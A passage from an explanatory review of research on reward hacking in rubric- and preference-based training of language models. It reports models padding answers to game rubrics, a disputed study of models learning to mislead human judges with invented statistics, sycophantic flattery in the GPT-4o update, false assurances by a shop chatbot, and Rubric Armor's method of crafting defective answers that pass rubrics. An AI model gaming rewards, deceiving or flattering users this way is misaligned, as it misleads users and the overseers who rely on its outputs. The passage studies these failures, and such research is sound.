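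The team sorted 53,447 false credits by the kind of mistake. In 36.0 percent, the answer met only some parts of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6 percent, the verifier gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the other 29.4 percent, the verifier accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

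Many of these mistakes are easy to confirm. If a criterion asks for three symptoms and the answer lists two, annotators can agree that one is missing even if they disagree about length or tone. It is less clear whether an answer meets a criterion when it only implies the required point, and a strict checker and a lenient one could both defend their verdicts.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds, because all three panel models must reject a credit before it counts. This holds only if the panel isn't too strict. The team compared the models with medical experts using macro-F1, which averages performance on passed and failed criteria so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the models used as the standard had only a modest advantage. The comparison also used answers from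 GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't test how well the panel judges answers from models trained to pass a rubric.

### The same answers without the rubric

Even a careful verifier can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier to those from the untrained model. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

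The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. The team classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer must contain, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6 percent went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of "must contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they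 met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated, misleading or slightly wrong.

The two percentages make the reversal look simpler than it is, because the judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions. They were told to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, accurate one, and to give full marks for conciseness only when "every sentence earns its place". The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same proportion of false claims would score lower. In the team's analysis, answers that met more "must contain" criteria made more false claims, but no larger a share of their claims was false. The comparison is therefore between a standard that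 mostly rewards coverage and one that explicitly penalises padding and mistakes. It doesn't show what patients or doctors would prefer.

The effect also depends on the rubric. HealthBench puts 22.5 percent of its weight on correctness and on avoiding faults. On the prompts with a clear winner under both methods, the judges preferred the trained model 68 percent of the time when they used HealthBench's rubrics, but preferred the untrained model 57 percent of the time without them. The overall score fell by only about a quarter of a point.

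### Missing criteria or the wrong sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds a similar reversal using a judge that always has a rubric. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had the same LLM judge score it on two sets of criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual cases, which resemble the training rubrics, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria kept out of training.

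These held-out criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user and makes it clear. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The researchers saw the incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Naming a relevant item without saying anything about it added 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

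They blame the weighted sum more than the criteria, because it lets an answer make up for missing an emergency by mentioning several easy things. To test this, they changed the training reward in different ways and scored the results on the held-out criteria.

| Training reward | Score on held-out physician criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 |
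| Weighted sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, plus one criterion on relevance and scope | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must be met in full | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, judged together with one overall mark | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the criterion on relevance and scope | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the way points add up matters. But adding one criterion while keeping the weighted sum recovered 8.2 points. The new criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria check. That closeness is also evidence that the original rubrics left something out. With both changes,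 the model was still 11 points below where it started.

Grouping criteria also requires judgment. If an answer had to meet all five criteria in the exercise example to earn any points, both answers would score zero, the short one for missing two benefits and the long one for the false claim. If it had to meet only the criterion about false claims to be eligible for points, the short answer would keep its 0.56 and the long one would score zero.

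The same study also casts doubt on treating a judge without a rubric as the final authority. Two LLM judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models in four domains. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
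| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both judges support the finding of Mahmoud and colleagues. In science, their verdicts on the same answers are almost opposite. The trained model's science answers were more complete but more repetitive, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given the completeness more weight than the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not. The same disagreement arose over the exercise answers, but here it is between two language models.

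### Can a fixed bias make two curves diverge?

Studies of reward hacking often plot two scores during training, one from the judge that supplies the reward and one from a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger one. On difficult HealthBench questions, the training judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model rose to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

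The stronger judge may have biases of its own, but the team argues that a fixed bias can't explain this pattern. A judge that is always 5 points too harsh lowers its whole curve by 5 points and leaves the shape unchanged. In symbols, if Q is the true quality of the answers,

training judge's score = Q + b₁

stronger judge's score = Q + b₂

If b₁ and b₂ are constant, both scores rise and fall with Q, so they can't move in opposite directions.

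The argument is valid, but a judge that always applies the same rule can become more biased as the answers change. Suppose answers grow from 2,000 to 12,000 characters while their true quality stays at 50. If the training judge adds 2 points for every extra 1,000 characters and the stronger judge deducts 1, the training judge's score rises by 20 points and the stronger judge's falls by 10.

Reward hacking normally works through a growing bias. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and define hacking as growth in the average bias while true quality stalls or falls. They added a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the training score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit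 the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The bonus stayed at 0.5, but its average effect grew as more answers earned it. The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature had often appeared in good answers early in training.

A stronger judge's biases against some answers could come to matter more in the same way and lower its curve. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the judge's errors change with the answers. Their other evidence is more convincing. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. Few readers would call that an improvement, so quality probably fell, though we can't measure the decline from the curves.

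People could check this directly by scoring a sample of answers from the point where the stronger judge's score peaked and another from the end of training. If that judge's scores are equally far from the human scores on both samples, its average bias hasn't changed. Neither this study nor the one by Mahmoud and colleagues includes that comparison.

The gap between two judges' verdicts can grow when the model they grade is trained. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one LLM judge passed and another failed the untrained model's answers on 27.5 percent of the physicians' criteria. After training, the figure was between 44 and 46 percent. The increase doesn't show which judge's verdicts moved further from those people would give.

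As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also propose leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 higher in science. Part of this gain could reflect style, because using the same judge for both models cancels out a constant bias but not a bias against repetitive formatting.

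### Do people agree more with a rubric?

If rubrics reduce disagreement about quality, people using them should agree more and recognise better work more reliably. Few studies have tested rubric scoring and pairwise comparison on the same people. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so with practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. A language model wrote documents at three intended levels of quality, and an experienced lawyer judged that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. Lawyers from the same pool either compared pairs of documents or scored them with rubrics written by legal experts.

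Comparison recovered the intended order much better than rubric scoring did. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In individual judgments, the document intended to be better won 66.9 percent of the time by comparison and 54.2 percent by rubric score, against 50 percent for guessing. Comparison also took less than half as long.

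The result depends on those particular rubrics and on the intended order being correct, but it counts against the idea that quality becomes clearer once experts have itemised it. The lawyers apparently noticed differences between whole documents that the criteria didn't capture. At 66.9 percent, single comparisons were still often wrong, and the near-perfect order appeared only after the team combined many of them.

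The choice of criteria can matter more than the care people take in applying them. In *RubricBench* (2026), annotators choosing between two answers matched the benchmark's verdict 92.0 percent of the time when they used a rubric written by people and 61.0 percent when they used one written by the language model Gemini. A rubric can therefore make people's verdicts more consistent, but a different rubric can lead them to different verdicts.

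Annotators can also disagree about what a rubric's criteria mean. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) had two people apply the same rubrics to generated images. They agreed on 88 percent of final labels for a Braille notetaker but only 64 percent for a guide cane, a cane used by blind people. One criterion required the body of the cane to have "sections that are a white color". One annotator thought this meant at least two white sections, but the person who wrote it meant that one was enough.

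Better wording can fix a misunderstanding like that one, but other criteria leave more to judgment. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9 percent of verdicts about criteria that require critical analysis. For criteria that test only whether an answer mentions something, the rate was 21.5 percent, no lower than the average for all criteria.

Clearer wording doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the rubric clauses that five LLM judges disagreed on most and had a language model rewrite them. This raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069 on a dataset of news summaries. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, so the method had identified the wording that the judges disagreed over. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, the rewriting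 didn't increase agreement even among the judges.

Splitting a general standard into separate criteria also has mixed results. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) finds that it doesn't consistently bring LLM judges' ratings closer to people's. The effect varied with how complex the original standard was and how the researchers combined the criteria.

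Rubrics seem to make some disagreements smaller and easier to locate, such as the one about white sections, but none of these studies shows that rubrics settle disputes about which answer is better. Much of the dispute moves to the writing of the rubric, when someone decides which items to include and how much each is worth.

### Faults that nobody listed

To improve rubrics, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write answers that earn full marks but contain a serious defect. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer says Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In another, a criterion requires a definition but doesn't specify what it must say, so a wrong definition passes.

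An attack counts as successful only if a separate LLM judge confirms that the defect is present and substantially lowers the answer's quality. The system then revises the rubric to catch the defect and attacks again, for up to seven rounds. With the revised rubrics, an LLM judge picked the preferred answer in 77.1 percent of test pairs on average, compared with 70.1 percent with rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt.

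The method depends on someone recognising a bad answer without the rubric, because that answer meets every criterion in the rubric. This is easy when the answer says Paris is in Asia. When the fault is that an answer is too long or too cautious, the separate judge has to decide the same question that divided the annotators, and that decision becomes a new criterion.

Failing a listed criterion doesn't always make an answer worse, either. One medical rubric in the training data for *Rubric Dropout* concerns the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow. It gives credit for the exact phrase "ligament laxity", for using each of two technical names at least twice, for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and for a brief, direct answer. A reply that the injury mostly affects children aged one to four, especially at two or three, would answer the question but miss the first three of these.

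A rubric is therefore most useful for confirming narrow claims. Researchers can show that a verifier gave credit for three symptoms when the answer listed only two. They can also confirm that an ordinary reward model overrated some answers. If the comparison answer meets every criterion met by the answer the model scored higher, and at least one more, it wins under any positive weights, though people could still object to the criteria. When each answer meets a criterion that the other misses, as in the example with the false claim about diabetes, the verdict depends on the weights, and researchers should report how far the weights could change before the verdict reversed.

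By this test, a rubric that only lists benefits to mention would favour the long answer in the original exercise pair, because both answers are accurate and the long one covers everything in the short one and more. The reward model would be right to score the long answer higher, and the three annotators who preferred the short one would be wrong. If the rubric also had a criterion for brevity, each answer would meet a criterion the other missed. The long answer would then be overrated only if brevity were worth more than the extra benefits, which is what the five annotators originally disagreed about.

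## Can people agree and still be wrong?

The exercise answers are hard to judge because both are accurate, so the votes depend on taste and purpose. In many other pairs, one answer contains a mistake that readers can easily overlook, such as a wrong dose or a study that doesn't exist. If most annotators overlook it, they will agree and be wrong.

### The jury calculation

The Marquis de Condorcet, who described the voting cycles mentioned earlier, also worked out when a majority can be trusted. Suppose that one of two answers really is better, and that each of five annotators picks it with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them pick it:

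P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that each annotator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |

Majority voting helps a great deal if each annotator is right 70 percent of the time. But if the flaw is so hard to see that each is right only 30 percent of the time, voting makes errors more likely, and a majority of 25 annotators will almost certainly choose the worse answer.

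The agreement rate doesn't distinguish accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. Two annotators who are each right 70 percent of the time agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of pairs, and so do two who are each right 30 percent of the time.

Carelessness alone won't push annotators below 50 percent, because someone who guesses is right half the time. To do worse, they need a shared reason to prefer the worse answer, such as its confident tone. This may happen on only some pairs. Suppose annotators are right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of pairs and 30 percent of the time on the rest. Their average is still 70 percent, but a majority of five is right on 79 percent of pairs, compared with 84 percent if they were right 70 percent of the time on every pair. Adding more annotators never raises the 79 percent figure above 81 percent.

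Results from a real task look similar. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people with web access check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual verdicts matched the reference labels, which came from more careful human checking, 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote, with about 5.5 verdicts per sentence, matched them 80.6 percent of the time, so it was still wrong on nearly one sentence in five. If the errors had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, the majority would have been right about 90 percent of the time. We can't tell from the shortfall how often most people were actively misled, because sentences on which everyone was guessing would also lower the majority's accuracy.

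### Confident, agreeable and wrong

Tone can mislead careful annotators. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, more so in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

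These crowdworkers were neither careless nor unusually divided. In an earlier part of the study with a similar set-up, they passed more than 97 percent of the attention checks, and their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 after correction for chance, which the researchers call good. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The main weakness is that the researchers used their own checks as the reference standard for testing their hypothesis.

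Agreeing with the user can have a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also improved its chances.

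The same study included a harder test, with 266 common misconceptions. For each, a reward model picked the most convincing of 4,096 answers that agreed with the misconception. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared that answer with one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer above the correction 45 percent of the time.

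### A disputed experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues report the largest effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training made people approve more answers but hardly made the answers more correct.

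| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, people recognised only about 30 percent of the model's wrong answers after it was trained. At that rate, shown in the last row of the jury table, a majority of five people judging independently would reject a wrong answer about 16 percent of the time. The trained model quoted invented statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers, and the programs written after training passed the few simple tests that people wrote.

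Researchers re-examined the code and found serious problems (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound convincing instead. When the critics repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. Wen and colleagues reply, in another version of the critique (*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*), that such truncation is common and that they withheld the passages to imitate judges who have no time to check.

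The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training on human feedback produces misleading answers of this kind. It weakens the human results much less, which the critics did not try to repeat. People read those wrong answers with the passage available and approved most of them. That finding matters more than the claim about training to anyone who uses a vote to confirm exploits.

### Newer models and newer data

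In more recent work, people still tend to like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people read an answer about an invented personal conflict, and in the second, they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, participants rated answers that took the user's side about 9 percent higher in quality than answers that didn't, and trusted the chatbot more. Answers that took the user's side also made participants more convinced that the user was in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, by 28 percent in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second.

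But annotators don't always reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user stated a fact correctly.

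On moral claims that the grader considered invalid, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So the error depends heavily on who votes and what they think they are voting for. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may choose the answer they enjoy, while a paid annotator may try to judge what would be good for someone else. The grader matched a human majority on 92 percent of test items, but people disagree about which moral claims are invalid.

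### Where annotators stop reading

Annotators can also make the same mistake because they all skip the same part of an answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, 300 people judged 1,000 pairs on a screen that blurred the words until they moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could see which words each person skipped.

Annotators rarely skipped the beginning of an answer, but skipped more and more words towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. They returned to the chosen answer 38.4 percent of the time and to the rejected one 25.4 percent of the time, which suggests they were confirming a choice they had already made.

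Suppose one answer is better written but has a serious mistake in its last paragraph. If 40 percent of annotators read that far and reject it, while the rest prefer it, a majority of five will reach the right verdict only 32 percent of the time. A low agreement rate wouldn't necessarily reveal that annotators were skipping text. In the study, pairs of annotators who agreed had read 58 percent of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57 percent.

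This is only a possible explanation, because the researchers didn't plant mistakes and count how many people missed them. Uncovering blurred text with a mouse is tedious and may have made people skip more than usual. Skipping can also be reasonable, since two sentences may be enough to show that an answer is hopeless. The risk is greatest when an answer starts well, because readers who skip the rest can miss later mistakes.

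### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This has already happened with a commercial chatbot. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

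The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI notes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this change and others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no dedicated test for sycophancy. It followed the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

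A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the ratings measured whether people liked the answers and the testers were worried about something else. The episode is weaker evidence that expert hunches are reliable, because OpenAI published no figures and didn't say in its account how often testers have felt that a model was slightly off when nothing was wrong. The company did promise to block future releases over such concerns, even when user trials look good.

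### Missed exploits and false ones

The same shared error can lead annotators to reject real exploits. Suppose a search finds 100 answers that a reward model overrates because of a hidden mistake, and each annotator has a 30 percent chance of judging each pair correctly. A majority vote of five annotators will confirm about 16 exploits and wrongly reject the other 84.

Now suppose that in 100 other pairs the reward model rightly scores a correct but cautious answer above a confident wrong one, but 70 percent of annotators prefer the wrong one. The vote will label about 84 of these pairs as exploits. If developers then retrain the reward model on those labels, they will train it to score the wrong answers higher. A second round with new annotators protects well against chance errors, but it won't help here because the new annotators will be misled too.

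A reward model trained on human preferences may have learned to give high scores to the same confident falsehoods that annotators prefer. When both rank the wrong answer higher, a search for disagreements between them will miss the error, so it never reaches a vote. A reference standard is therefore most useful when its mistakes differ from the reward model's, even if it is no more accurate overall.

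### More time, better sources and assistance

Giving people more time is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more errors. However, the correct answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. So people can get these questions right given enough time to read the passage, though few annotation projects could pay for that much time.

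The people who checked Gemini's sentences could search the web and were still wrong a quarter of the time, so access to sources isn't enough. Software may check more thoroughly. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), LLM judges with checking tools reached the correct verdict on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. This approach works only for claims that someone can look up.

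The effect of AI assistance depends on what the assistant shows. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of help on the sentences their AI checker was least sure about. When people saw the checker's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the checker's search results and quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Taking the AI's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise the verdict of people shown only this evidence, gave 91.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. But as people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help became harmful.

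Explanations are risky because a wrong verdict can come with a good explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not check the answers themselves. Showing them the model's reasoning or an explanation made them accept more answers, right or wrong. Only arguments for and against the answer made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

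People do better when they can check the reasoning. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 72.5 percent accuracy for people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and 48.5 percent for those who saw only the prediction. The explanation also helped people correct more of the AI's mistakes, 47.5 percent against 27.5, though they still left more than half uncorrected. Explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument.

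Replacing the annotators with LLM judges doesn't remove the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with the answer. Two of the newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected these answers more often.

### Asking again later

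Another remedy is to wait until people know how an answer turned out before asking them to rate it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this could matter. It uses a simulated shop in which a chatbot knows more about the products than the customer. After the chatbot was trained for immediate customer satisfaction, the share of cases in which it falsely said a product had a feature rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. When it had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

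*RLHS* (2025) tested delayed judgement with 200 people in a similar shop. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could question a chatbot before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot straight away, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The study used two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after seeing a simulated outcome.

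| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, but later ratings by the same people showed a clear difference.

Few answers can be checked quickly against an outcome. A shopper finds out within minutes whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who takes career advice may not know for years whether it was good, and a poem has no outcome to check. Judgements made later reflect luck as well as quality, since sensible advice about a risky decision can still end badly.

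### When may researchers overrule users?

Each of these remedies lets a second verdict overrule the first. Whether that is justified depends partly on what annotators' verdicts are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between treating them as an extension of the developer's own judgement, as evidence about some further fact, and as having authority in themselves. If verdicts are evidence, better evidence can outweigh them, but if people have a right to decide how their chatbot answers, a researcher's disagreement is not enough to overrule them.

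A factual mistake is the easiest case. A voter who asks for a safe dose wants the correct one, so correcting a vote for the wrong dose serves their purpose. The shopping experiment is nearly as clear, because the customers changed their own ratings once they knew what they had bought.

The conflict experiments are harder to judge. Cheng and colleagues took their invented conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so calling the supportive answers bad means preferring one crowd's verdict to another's. In the live conversations, participants discussed conflicts of their own that were chosen to be ambiguous, and no outsider knew who was right. Becoming less willing to apologise is a harm if someone was at fault, but not necessarily if they weren't. Some people may also want comfort first and criticism later, and a chatbot that always challenges them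 would serve them badly.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty after withdrawing its update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Some of those users presumably liked the withdrawn version. OpenAI could still defend the decision, because its published rules already discouraged sycophancy, and flattery that encourages impulsive actions can hurt people who enjoy it. Critics can dispute both the rule and the likely harm.

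Researchers who overrule a vote should therefore name what the annotators missed and, where they can, show it to them and ask again. If the annotators change their minds, the verdict still comes from them. If they understand the objection and prefer the answer anyway, a researcher who still calls it an exploit has to argue that answers should be judged by something other than the annotators' preferences. The exercise pair contains no mistake to point out, so the two annotators who like the longer answer would have no reason to change their votes.

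## Do expert panels settle the question?

Someone has to find a mistake before researchers can show it to the annotators who missed it, and finding it often takes specialist knowledge. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined people's conversations with chatbots for factual errors. In a sample of 50, 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book by a real author, and two users chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until they caught it making things up.

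Knowledge also helps judges avoid rejecting correct answers. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe two LLM judges that dismissed a film's real box-office figure as fabricated because they had read *yi*, a Chinese unit of 100 million, as a billion.

A single expert can miss things too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who assessed cancer research papers generally named different limitations, and some language models caught errors that the human evaluator missed. A panel therefore has several experts judge each answer separately. If they disagree, they can adjudicate by discussing the case or asking another expert for a deciding vote.

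### How often experts agree

Three studies that use expert judgements measure different things. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the physicians' verdicts behind OpenAI's medical benchmark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work from their own occupations, such as legal documents and slide decks. In *PRBench*, experts approved 93.9 percent of the legal and financial criteria, and experts also applied those criteria to answers.

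| Study | Experts | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Whether an answer meets one criterion | Same verdict in 77.5% of cases |
| *PRBench* | Lawyers and finance specialists, two per answer | Whether an answer meets each criterion | Kappa 0.589 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in 44 occupations | Whether an AI's work or a person's is better | 70.8%, with half credit for some ties |

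The physicians agreed 77.5 percent of the time, but they would have agreed on about 65 percent of cases by chance, because they judged that the answer met the criterion 77 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55 to 75 percent from HealthBench's developers. That range probably comes from a measure like macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, since macro-F1 between physicians ran from 0.57 to 0.73.

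PRBench's higher kappa may reflect how its experts wrote the criteria. Each criterion had to cover a single point and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it. The test covered 101 tasks, and PRBench's LLM judge, o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.603).

Neither figure measures how often experts would prefer the same answer. If two physicians agree on 78 percent of criteria and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all ten criteria in a list only 8 percent of the time. Their total scores could still be close, because one physician may be stricter on some criteria and more lenient on others. They could also agree on every criterion and still prefer different answers, if one of them cares about something the list leaves out.

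GDPval comes closer to the judgement that an exploit claim needs, because its graders compared whole pieces of work. They spent over an hour on each comparison, on average. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0 if the grader prefers the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A grader who prefers the AI's work and one who calls a tie count as half agreeing. Graders who chose among the three verdicts at random would score about 56 percent on this measure, so the experts' 70.8 percent still leaves a lot of disagreement. Agreement was highest for the weaker AI models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Experts probably agree least on the subtle cases, where a search for overrated answers would most need their judgment.

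Better information about the user might help more than better experts. HealthBench's physicians had marked which prompts left out information or were ambiguous, and which raised questions that medicine can't answer with certainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases in the first group, 13.4 percent of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty. Doctors can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unclear, but they can't agree on the right advice for a patient whose age and symptoms they have to guess. The exercise question also leaves out information about the user.

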